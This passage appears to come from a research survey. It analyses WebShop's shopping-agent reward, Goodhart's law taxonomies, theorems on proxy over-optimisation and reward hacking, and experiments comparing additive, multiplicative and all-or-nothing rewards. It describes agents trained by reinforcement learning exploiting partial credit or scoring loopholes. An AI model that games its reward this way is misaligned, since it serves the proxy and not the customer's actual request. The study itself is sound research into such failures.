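Some later environments and training methods give such purchases less reward. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a shopping environment, has a version of the WebShop reward that falls sharply if any one requirement fails. *VH-GPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, gives a reward of 10 for a WebShop purchase that scores exactly 1 and no task reward for anything less. Under this rule, the shirt would earn nothing, which seems right, but so would a good purchase with one unrecognised synonym. The palette would earn the full 10, whether or not it was suitable. The stricter rule removes the reward for obviously incomplete purchases, but it makes training depend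 entirely on whether the program assigns perfect scores correctly.

### The revised reward of 2022

In late 2022, three of WebShop's four creators, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, tried to correct the missed synonyms with a revised reward called V2, presented in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*. V2 keeps the type factor, the point for price and the overall formula, but changes how the program matches attributes and options.

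Yang's thesis describes three changes in V2. V2 accepts near-identical spellings, such as "light weight" for "lightweight", and looks for synonyms, such as "easy to carry". It also searches the rest of the product information for a requested property, so a product with "organic" in its title can earn the point even if "organic" is not one of its options.

| Shoppers | Scored by | Attributes | Options | Overall |
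|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Original program | 71.7 | 50.5 | 72.4 |
| Average | V2 | 74.1 | 55.0 | 74.9 |
| Average | Graders | 75.3 | 57.0 | 76.3 |
| Expert | Original program | 78.1 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Expert | V2 | 85.2 | 64.9 | 87.7 |
| Expert | Graders | 88.2 | 66.8 | 89.9 |

V2 removed about three quarters of the gap between the program and the graders for experts, and almost two thirds for average workers. (The average workers' V2 score, 74.9, is the same number that the WebShop paper gives for the original program, so one of the two may be a copying error.) Yang inspected 20 of the 200 episodes by hand and found that the improvement came from V2's handling of spellings and synonyms. Some matches still failed because one text had "three" and the other "3", and others because the program looked up synonyms without context and did not distinguish "blue" the colour from "blue" the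 mood.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well V2 agrees with human graders. The graders' averages are identical to those in the first check, so the comparison evidently used the same 200 episodes that had revealed the original program's faults. A fair test would have used new purchases. Yang also reports that V2 never scored an episode higher than the graders did. This is better evidence than the same finding for the original program, because V2's synonym search could have credited something that a grader would reject. But the graders were still using the formula and the stored record, and the purchases still came from people rather than agents.

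It is also unclear how well these figures apply to the program that researchers download. Both Yao et al. and Yang say that the original program required exact matches. The released program uses fuzzy matching and searches titles and descriptions for attributes, which is part of what V2 does. It appears to be stricter than V2 about options, because the Mitchum antiperspirant lost a point even though "Powder Fresh" was in its title. Its rate of missed matches is therefore probably between the original's and V2's, but neither check measured it directly.

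### What looser matching costs

A program that accepts more wordings will miss fewer genuine matches, but it will also accept more false ones unless it can tell the two apart. A synonym list alone can't do this when the right answer depends on the product. For example, "easy to carry" is a reasonable substitute for "lightweight" when the product is a folding chair, but not when it is a heavy suitcase with a good handle.

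The human graders took into account which other options were on the page. When the shopper was asked for cyan, they gave no credit for blue if cyan was available. A program that treats the two colours as synonyms would give credit either way, so an agent trained on its score would get no extra reward for choosing cyan.

Searching the whole listing would rightly credit the antiperspirant, but it has a similar problem. A shirt's description might say that it comes in black, navy and purple. If the program counts the colour as matched because "purple" appears in that text, an agent can earn the point without selecting purple, and the customer may receive a black shirt. The program could avoid this by searching the text only when the page has no colour buttons. It would still wrongly credit the cabinet lights, because their title mentions a universal remote control.

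V2 is almost certainly better for measuring human shoppers, whose scores suffered mainly from missed synonyms, but it is less clear whether it is better for training agents. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false positives did far more damage than false negatives, so a change that removes many false negatives and adds a few false positives could improve agreement with human judgement and still produce a worse agent.

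### Agreement when the shopper maximises the score

A matching error can be rare in human purchases but common in an agent's. Suppose the program wrongly gives full marks to one in every thousand unsuitable listings, and looser matching raises this to one in a hundred. Among 200 human purchases, the looser program would make at most two such errors on average, and fewer if most of the purchases were suitable. But a WebShop search returns 50 products. If all 50 are unsuitable and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, with the stricter program and 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with the looser one. An agent that always buys the highest-scoring product will buy such a listing whenever one appears.

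Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because sellers copy each other's phrases. A trained agent also can't see the scores before it buys, so it has to learn which features of a listing tend to go with a high reward. It therefore searches less thoroughly than the calculation assumes, but the effect is in the same direction. Training may also lead an agent to make kinds of purchase that no person in the sample made, a problem known as extremal Goodhart.

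Yao and colleagues built an oracle shopper that maximises the task score. Using the experts' last search queries, it scored 95.5, compared with 82.1 for the experts, who chose products by reading the pages.

Some of the oracle's advantage must be real, because it checks hundreds of combinations, more than a person would have the patience to try. Some must come from missed synonyms, since the oracle always picks a listing with the exact wording over an equally good one without it. The rest would be purchases like the cabinet lights. Yao and colleagues used the oracle to separate the difficulty of searching from that of choosing, and they report no hand scores for its purchases. Grading 100 of its purchases with perfect scores against the instructions alone would be a much harder test of the lower-bound claim than the 200 human purchases were.

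## Goodhart's law and the ways a proxy fails

An oracle that buys whatever scores highest will sometimes buy kitchen lights for a customer who wanted a remote control. Goodhart's law predicts such failures but doesn't explain them. A high score can go with a bad purchase for several reasons, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The differences matter because a fix for one may not fix another.

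### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic setup, a "regulator" cannot act on the goal directly, so it keeps only the options whose proxy value exceeds a cut-off. For a web agent, the regulator is the developer, the options are purchases or whole policies, and the proxy is the reward. The shopping examples below are invented.

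**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a results page scores ten pairs of boots mostly on how well they keep out rain, but also on whether the seller wrote "waterproof" or "keeps feet dry". The pair with the highest score is probably good, but its seller probably also wrote "waterproof", so the boots are not quite as good as their score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

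**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when an agent leaves the range in which somebody checked the proxy. Suppose that, among ordinary listings, those with more of the requested phrases fit the request better. An agent seeking the most phrases may choose a listing whose title is a string of forty search terms, where that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line that fits only the middle of a curve, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

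**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone optimises for something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose shoppers who read five product pages tend to buy better products, because careful people do both. If a developer adds a reward for each page opened, the agent may open five pages, ignore them and buy the first product. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against learned scores, gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may rise with length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

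**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another party with different goals. For example, a seller might learn that shopping agents favour listings with the phrase "memory foam" and add it to the description of a flat rubber sandal, making the phrase a worse guide than it was before agents relied on it. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

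WebShop's sellers can't react to its reward, because the store is a fixed copy of old Amazon pages. But many of them had already written their titles to attract searches, so the words that earned the cabinet lights full marks may have been chosen for that purpose. The score could also be due to noise in the matching program, or to a kind of listing for which the program's threshold was never suitable. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together.

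The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The categories are also hard to apply to trained agents. If reinforcement learning teaches an agent to exploit a scoring flaw, the agent might count as an adversary, or training might have moved it into an extreme region. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. It assumes that its models were too weak to do this, and warns that its results may not hold for stronger ones.

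The categories still help in choosing a remedy. Better synonym matching reduces noise, and tests on strange listings may reveal extremal failures, but neither stops a seller who adapts to the new rules.

### The score as goal plus error

The simplest mathematical model covers the regressional case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write it as

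M = G + ξ

where M is the measure (here, the score), G is the goal (what the purchase is really worth to the customer) and ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the error. Let all three have an average of zero, so that a positive G means a better purchase than usual. Suppose also that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, meaning that they follow the familiar bell curve. The expected value of a purchase with score m is then

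E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

where the variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity is spread. If the goal and the error have equal variances, expected G is half of M. If the error's variance is four times the goal's, it is a fifth. A purchase that scores 3 points above average is then only 1.5 or 0.6 points better than average.

Selecting on the score still helps. Suppose an agent sees 50 products and buys the one with the highest score. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If G has a standard deviation of 1, this gives the following results.

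| Error variance ÷ goal variance | Correlation of M and G | Average score of the purchase | Average true value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 5.03 | 1.01 |

The winning product's average score is highest when the score is least accurate. Even then, the purchase is a full point better than a random one, and a longer search improves it further. Searching 1,000 products instead of 50 raises the average score in the last row from 5.03 to about 7.25 and the true value from 1.01 to 1.45, so the customer gets a fifth of the apparent improvement.

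El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G among the highest-scoring purchases tends towards zero as the selection gets stricter. This happens very slowly when the error is small. They roughly estimate that if the error's variance is a sixteenth of the goal's, the score remains a good guide until the selection is narrower than the top 0.03%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

These results depend on how rare large errors are. When errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a very high score almost has to come partly from real quality. Large errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, so a single one can account for a high score by itself.

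El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a case in which G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x⁴. To score at least 4, a perfect product (G = 1) needs an error of at least 3, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error of at least 4. The perfect product is then (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2, times as likely to reach the cut-off. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, it would be about 43 times as likely. If the cut-off rises to 100, the power-law ratio falls to 1.04, and a high score is almost no evidence of the product's value. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the selected products first rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random choice.

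Among the top scores, the relationship between score and quality can even turn negative. In this power law, errors above a threshold x average 4x/3. Perfect products need an error of at least 3 to reach the cut-off of 4, so those that reach it have errors averaging 4 and score 5 on average. Worthless products need an error of at least 4, so they reach the cut-off less often, but those that do score 5.33 on average. An agent that prefers the higher scores within this group will therefore tend to choose the worse products.

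El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the score further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign Goodhart" for cases where optimising the score keeps helping the goal. The labels depend on the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers.

| Goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal under stricter selection | Kind |
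|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls slowly towards 0 | Keeps rising | Very weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Reaches 0 | Rises, then stays level | Weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then falls to the unselected average | Strong |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising | Benign |

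These theorems cover particular distributions, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for broader classes. If the error is independent of the goal and has a tail lighter than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, strict enough selection can raise the expected goal to any level. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to its average without selection as selection becomes stricter. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although under independence it is no worse than a random choice.

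For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how strictly one can safely select on a score, given its correlation with the goal before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, one should select no more strictly than the top 49%, and at 0.99, no more strictly than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

### Errors that depend on the purchase

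Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the purchase's true quality. This is doubtful for real scores, because a program may make larger mistakes on bad products than on good ones, for example if sellers of bad products describe them less honestly.

In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, it favours those options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

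Majka and El-Mhamdi study whether the tail results hold when the goal and the error are not independent. When both have light tails, they find that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect. When the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one, they give an example where over-optimisation occurs at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is.

The reassuring half of this can't hold for every kind of dependence, because Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with light tails. The goal, G, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score equals G for any option with G below −1 or above 1, and for the mediocre options in between it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is vastly more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an option with a G of 10, so selecting for very high scores finds mediocre options.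 Kwa and colleagues state that the expected value of G tends to 0. By their own definitions it should tend to 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way G stops improving while the score keeps rising.

Selection can also make things worse than they were at a milder stage, with nothing but normal distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a model produces n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose right answers have a higher average score than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A few extra attempts help, because of the higher average. With enough attempts, the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring right one. This happens at roughly

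n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 attempts. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. The formula is an approximation and doesn't give the exact best number of attempts, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to something that few developers measure.

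### What carries over to a matching score

WebShop's reward can't exceed 1. If the true value of a purchase is also on a scale from 0 to 1, the error must lie between −1 and 1, so it has no heavy tail and can't produce the strong Goodhart effect that comes from power-law errors. A wrong product can at most tie with a perfect one that the program has scored correctly. The rule of thumb for heavy tails doesn't apply either. WebShop's scores and the graders' have a correlation of 0.856 for average workers, and at that correlation, following the rule would mean never choosing more strictly than the top 60% of purchases, which would make the score nearly useless.

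This reassurance depends on the goal being bounded too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a well-behaved measure can still have a heavy-tailed error if the goal has a heavy tail on the negative side. After most bad purchases, the customer loses the price of the product or has to return it. A faulty charger that burns down a house does far more harm, but the score is still 1 if the listing matches. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents their catastrophic case, but that capped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no reason to account for enormous gains or losses.

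Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down what people want and so nobody can measure the tail of the error. They acknowledge that the supporting theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their conclusion extends these theorems by analogy, which is weaker for a shopping score whose limits are known.

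The guarantee that light-tailed errors are harmless doesn't carry over either. It assumes that the error is independent of the goal and that the goal can rise without limit. On a bounded scale, the goal has a maximum, and the error depends on the goal because a perfect purchase can only be underrated and a worthless one can only be overrated.

Accuracy can also collapse when the score is bounded. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker could only accept or reject an answer, yet accuracy collapsed in the "python" run. No single error was large, but nearly every answer came to exploit the same small loophole. The tail theorems describe selection from a fixed population, but training changes what the agent produces.

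### Ties at the top

A bounded score mostly fails in a different way, by being unable to rank the options that reach its maximum. WebShop's formula has few possible values, and many products score the maximum of 1. The sneaker instruction, for example, has four requirements including the price, so a product of the right type can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Suppose 10% of the available products would suit the customer, and the program gives full marks to 80% of the suitable ones and 1% of the rest. Of the products with full marks, the suitable share is

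(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 90%

An agent that always buys a product with full marks, choosing among them at random, will satisfy the customer about 90% of the time. Its success rate is already 100%, so optimising the score further cannot help it identify the tenth of its purchases that are wrong. This is called saturation, and the level at which it sets in depends on the request as well as the program. If only 1% of products are suitable, the agent will satisfy the customer only about 45% of the time under the same program, because the unsuitable products that could falsely match far outnumber the suitable ones.

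Saturation also limits what the agent learns. When every attempt at a task scores 1, none has an advantage over the others, so training on them doesn't teach the agent to prefer the better product, the better-reviewed seller or the faster delivery.

Properties that the reward doesn't score can then drift. Suppose sellers who fill their listings with search terms also tend to sell flimsy goods. An agent that learns to favour these listings because they match more reliably will buy flimsier goods as training goes on, even though the reward doesn't measure quality. If these sellers tended to sell better-made goods instead, quality would improve by accident. The tail theorems don't determine which way an unscored property drifts, but a separate theorem on omitted attributes covers cases where scored and unscored properties compete for the same resources.

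Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many learned scores produce too few ties. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one widely used scoring model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who had not, got −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. A model trained on such a score learns to pursue differences that don't matter to the user.

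Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two properties separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer gets a higher score than a worse one, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get the same score. To improve specificity, they group scores that differ by no more than the scoring model's uncertainty and treat each group as a tie. In one experiment, they trained a model on a reward for following instructions mixed with an irrelevant reward for style. The model over-optimised style at the expense of the instructions when trained on the raw mixture, but kept following the instructions when trained on grouped scores. On unmodified scoring models, grouping was never significantly worse than the raw scores and often much better.

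By this standard, WebShop correctly gives two suitable red shirts the same score. It also gives a remote control and a set of cabinet lights the same score, which is a failure of discriminative ability that a coarser score would not fix.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), a theoretical analysis of scoring for language-model training, also finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. A proxy that ranks the worst answers in exactly the wrong order can still guide training well if it ranks the best ones correctly. For WebShop, this suggests that scoring one unsuitable product at 1.0 matters more than misjudging several at 0.3, at least for an agent that often reaches 1.0. The application to shopping is an analogy, since the analysis concerns language-model answers.

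### When a proxy can be hacked

The models so far need assumptions about how errors are distributed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do without them by asking only whether improving the proxy could ever make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

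J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if there is a pair of policies where the one that is worse for the user gets the higher score. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, though it may still give two policies the same score when the user would prefer one of them.

Weighting every requirement equally can be enough to reverse a customer's preferences. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, and their numbers also work for the black-and-blue sneakers. Suppose a customer values the right colour at 1, soft soles at 1.5 and waterproofing at 3. A leaking pair with the right colour and soft soles is worth 2.5 to this customer, and a waterproof pair with neither is worth 3, but WebShop gives the leaking pair 0.75 and the waterproof pair 0.5. If waterproofing were worth only 2, equal weights would never reverse the customer's preferences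 among such pairs.

The main theorem is much more restrictive because it considers all policies, including those that choose at random. Suppose a perfect purchase is worth 1 to the customer, the right shirt in a slightly wrong shade 0.6, and an unrelated product 0. An all-or-nothing reward, like the one in *VH-GPO*, gives them 1, 0 and 0, so it never ranks a worse purchase above a better one among these three. But an agent that flips a coin between the perfect purchase and the unrelated product gets an average reward of 0.5, while an agent that always buys the off-shade shirt gets 0. The reward is therefore hackable, because the coin-flipper scores higher even though its purchases are worth less to the customer on average, 0.5 compared with 0.6.

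Skalse and colleagues prove that, for nearly every proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Over the set of all policies, a proxy avoids this only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the two rewards apply different weights to the same frequencies. Outside those two exceptions, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't avoid the problem.

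For any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists, even if it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the user would. This applies to a developer choosing among fifty finished agents, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that WebShop's reward is one.

An agent trained on WebShop will not necessarily hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never reach the policies that cause the reversal. In the sneaker example, a capable agent would normally find a pair that meets every requirement, so it would not have to choose between a leaking pair and a red one. The reversal matters when the agent finds no such product, as happened to WebShop's oracle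 on about 15% of the test instructions when it searched with their full text.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information is available, some proxy does better than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. WebShop agents can only search, click and buy, so the catastrophe theorem is at most a loose analogy for a simulated shop, and Goldilocks' law is closer to what developers hope for there.

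*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less demanding definition of hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent before training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. WebShop's reward would not be hackable under this definition if the policy that maximised it occasionally bought cabinet lights but still served customers better than the untrained agent did. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, it would be hackable if it ranked any two policies in the wrong order.

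## Partial credit and what agents learn from it

The theorems don't establish what agents learn from a score like WebShop's. Much of the evidence from real training runs concerns partial credit, the reward for a purchase that meets some but not all of the requirements. Partial credit helps a weak agent start learning, but it also rewards purchases that a customer might send back.

### Why reward a failed purchase

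An all-or-nothing reward gives a weak agent almost nothing to learn from. For example, GRPO, a common training method, compares groups of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group scores 0, none has an advantage, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

An agent that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance (0.99^8) of failing all eight attempts in a group. That chance falls to about 30% at a success rate of 14%, and to about 5% at 32%. These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, a weak agent fails some tasks nearly every time, so it wastes more groups than calculated here.

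In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict a real online shopper's next action. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only exactly correct predictions raised the model's accuracy from 0.32% to 1.01%. Training the model only to imitate recorded examples of correct actions instead raised accuracy to 16.76%.

Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, so a group of attempts with no successes can still change the policy. The reason *ShopSimulator* gives for using partial credit is that an agent can't easily learn a task in stages under a binary reward. But partial credit isn't always enough. When Yao and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model BERT by reinforcement learning alone, with WebShop's usual partial-credit reward, it did worse than a rule that buys the first search result. Their best agents first learned by imitation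 from about a thousand recorded human shopping episodes.

### Higher scores without more successes

WebShop's simplest baseline, which buys the first search result, gets most of its task score of 45.6 from partial credit. An agent trained to maximise average reward can therefore raise that reward by making more purchases that only partly match the request.

Yao and colleagues compared an agent trained by imitation with the same agent after reinforcement learning. The agent used one model to write search queries and another to choose what to click, both trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the second model, which could also pick from ten queries generated by the first. The table includes their hand-scored tests on the real Amazon and eBay sites.

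| Site | Training | Task score | Success rate | Requested options matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 38.9% |
| Amazon | Imitation | 61.5 | 27% | 53.7% |
| Amazon | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 25% | 47.0% |
| eBay | Imitation | 58.2 | 21% | 52.3% |
| eBay | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 21% | 39.5% |

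On WebShop, the task score rose by 2.5 points and the success rate fell by 0.4. The fall is too small to be meaningful, since the imitation agent's success rate had a spread of 2.42 points over repeated trials (presumably a standard deviation). The rise is slightly larger than the task score's spread of 1.94, so with three trials it is suggestive at best. The imitation agent did about as well with a trivial change. When it always used its highest-ranked search query instead of picking one of its top five at random, it scored 61.96 with a success rate of 30.8%.

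Reinforcement learning changed the agent's behaviour more clearly than its score. The average WebShop episode shortened from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent opened fewer products and tried fewer searches. It did better on attributes, product type and price, but selected fewer of the requested options. The same pattern appeared on Amazon and eBay. Yao and colleagues say the agent became more "greedy" and less "exploratory".

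WebShop's formula can make buying a partial match a sensible strategy. Suppose an agent has found red sneakers that match the request in everything except colour and score 0.75, and it can either buy them or search again. If a new search leads to the right pair with probability p, and otherwise to a pair scoring 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, so searching is better only if p is above 0.5. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the red pair scores zero, so searching is better whenever p is above zero.

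Because the agent chose each action from the current page alone, it couldn't remember the red pair and return to it if another search found nothing better. The training method also includes a discount factor, and any value below 1 further favours a quick purchase.

It is hard to say whether customers were better or worse off, because that depends on how much they mind a wrong size or colour. The hand scores from Amazon and eBay don't measure this, since the graders used WebShop's formula.

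### Adding or multiplying the requirements

*ShopSimulator*, published in January 2026, compares two kinds of partial credit. Its environment is a Chinese-language store with products from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Each task has one target product, and annotators checked that no similar product fully met the request. For training and testing, the researchers used a catalogue of about 24,000 products, with around 120 similar ones in each of the smallest categories.

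The additive reward is WebShop's formula. The alternative multiplies the parts instead of adding them:

multiplicative reward = type factor × (attributes matched ÷ attributes requested) × (options matched ÷ options requested) × price point

The sneaker request, which has two attributes, one option and a limit of 90 dollars, shows how the rewards differ.

| Purchase | Additive | Multiplicative | All-or-nothing |
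|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Not waterproof, otherwise right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red, otherwise right | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| $95, otherwise right | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, hard soles, not waterproof, $40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplicative reward removes most of the easy points, but it doesn't rank the failures sensibly. It gives the leaking pair 0.5 and the red pair 0 because the request has two attributes and one option, even though someone who wants shoes for wet weather would probably prefer the red pair.

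*ShopSimulator* trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, with GRPO, using a separate run for each of four scenarios. Each run had 200 updates, with 32 tasks per update and eight attempts per task, or 51,200 episodes. In the single-turn scenario, the agent receives the whole request at the start. In the multi-turn scenario, another language model plays a shopper who begins vaguely and gives details only when the agent asks. The other two scenarios are personalised versions of these, in which some of the shopper's preferences appear only in a user profile.

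The table gives the success rates and the additive scores on the test tasks.

| Scenario | Success, untrained | Success, additive training | Success, multiplicative training | Additive score, additive training | Additive score, multiplicative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 14.13% | 28.07% | 30.19% | 59.34 | 62.52 |
| Multi-turn | 6.48% | 18.64% | 22.32% | 49.55 | 53.89 |
| Single-turn, personalised | 17.24% | 32.98% | 38.37% | 66.91 | 69.07 |
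| Multi-turn, personalised | 13.63% | 28.44% | 28.29% | 63.20 | 64.01 |

*ShopSimulator* concludes that the multiplicative reward "consistently outperforms" the additive one across all four scenarios. The multiplicative reward did lead to higher additive and multiplicative scores in all four, but it led to a very slightly lower success rate in the personalised multi-turn scenario.

The differences are also small, given that no spread over repeated runs was reported. Even if each test had used all of the roughly 2,800 evaluation tasks, the difference between two independent success rates near 30% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Training adds more variation. In the WebShop experiments of *VH-GPO*, success rates for the same method had standard deviations of 0.6 to 4.7 points over three runs. The advantages of 2.1 and 3.7 points could therefore be due to chance, while the 5.4-point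 advantage is less likely to be. The evidence favours the multiplicative reward mainly because it gave higher additive and multiplicative scores every time.

### A poor signal or over-optimisation?

Multiplicative training produced the higher additive score in all four scenarios, which suggests that these results are not a case of Goodhart's law. If the agent trained on the additive reward had over-optimised it, collecting easy points at the expense of complete purchases, that agent should have had the higher additive score and the lower success rate. It was not close to maximising its own reward, and could have earned more by shopping like the other agent. Its success rate also at least roughly doubled in every scenario, so there was no sign of the true objective stalling while the proxy rose.

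A more likely explanation is that the additive reward is a poor signal to learn from. Suppose four attempts at the sneaker request produce one perfect purchase, two red pairs that are otherwise right, and one red pair with hard soles that isn't waterproof. The additive rewards are 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, with an average of 0.69. GRPO then gives the perfect purchase an advantage of about +1.15 and each otherwise correct red pair about +0.23, so it makes buying such a pair more likely even though the group contains a better purchase. The multiplicative rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give the perfect purchase an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training discourages all three wrong purchases.

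*ShopSimulator* gives a similar explanation. Because one unmet requirement can lower the whole reward, the multiplicative reward concentrates training on whatever the agent does worst, usually attributes and options. In the single-turn scenario, the agent trained on this reward matched 38.4% of the requested options and 64.0% of the attributes, compared with 36.4% and 60.5% for the additively trained agent.

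The paper's figures give little support for its suggestion that additive training favours completing the task over getting it right. In the personalised single-turn scenario, the additively trained agent made a purchase slightly more often than the multiplicatively trained one, in 99.8% of episodes compared with 97.3%. In the ordinary multi-turn scenario it did so less often, in 92.6% compared with 97.5%. Part of the multiplicative reward's advantage in that scenario came from finishing more often, as the gap in success shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.8 when only completed purchases are counted.

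Imitation mattered more than the choice of reward formula. In three of the four scenarios, Qwen3-8B succeeded more often after learning from 6,000 successful episodes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than after reinforcement learning with either reward. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning on the multiplicative reward was the best method in all four, with success rates from 34.4% to 57.3%. The paper doesn't report results for imitation followed by reinforcement learning on the additive reward, so it doesn't show whether the formula still matters after imitation.

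In the personalised single-turn scenario, reinforcement learning raised the imitation agent's success rate from 31.0% to 57.3%, but the share of episodes ending in a purchase fell from 97.7% to 83.1%. One possible reason is that most imperfect purchases earn little or nothing under the multiplicative reward, so the agent loses little by not buying. Under the additive reward, buying something nearly always earns more than buying nothing. Most customers would rather hear that the agent had found nothing suitable than receive the wrong product, so in this respect the multiplicative reward is closer to what they want.

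### All-or-nothing rewards in practice

*VH-GPO* gives no task reward for an imperfect WebShop purchase, and its results suggest that partial credit is less necessary than the argument about weak agents implies. With this all-or-nothing reward, ordinary GRPO reached a 71.6% success rate with both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The agents' task scores were also high, at 86.0 and 83.4 respectively, even though training never rewarded a partial match.

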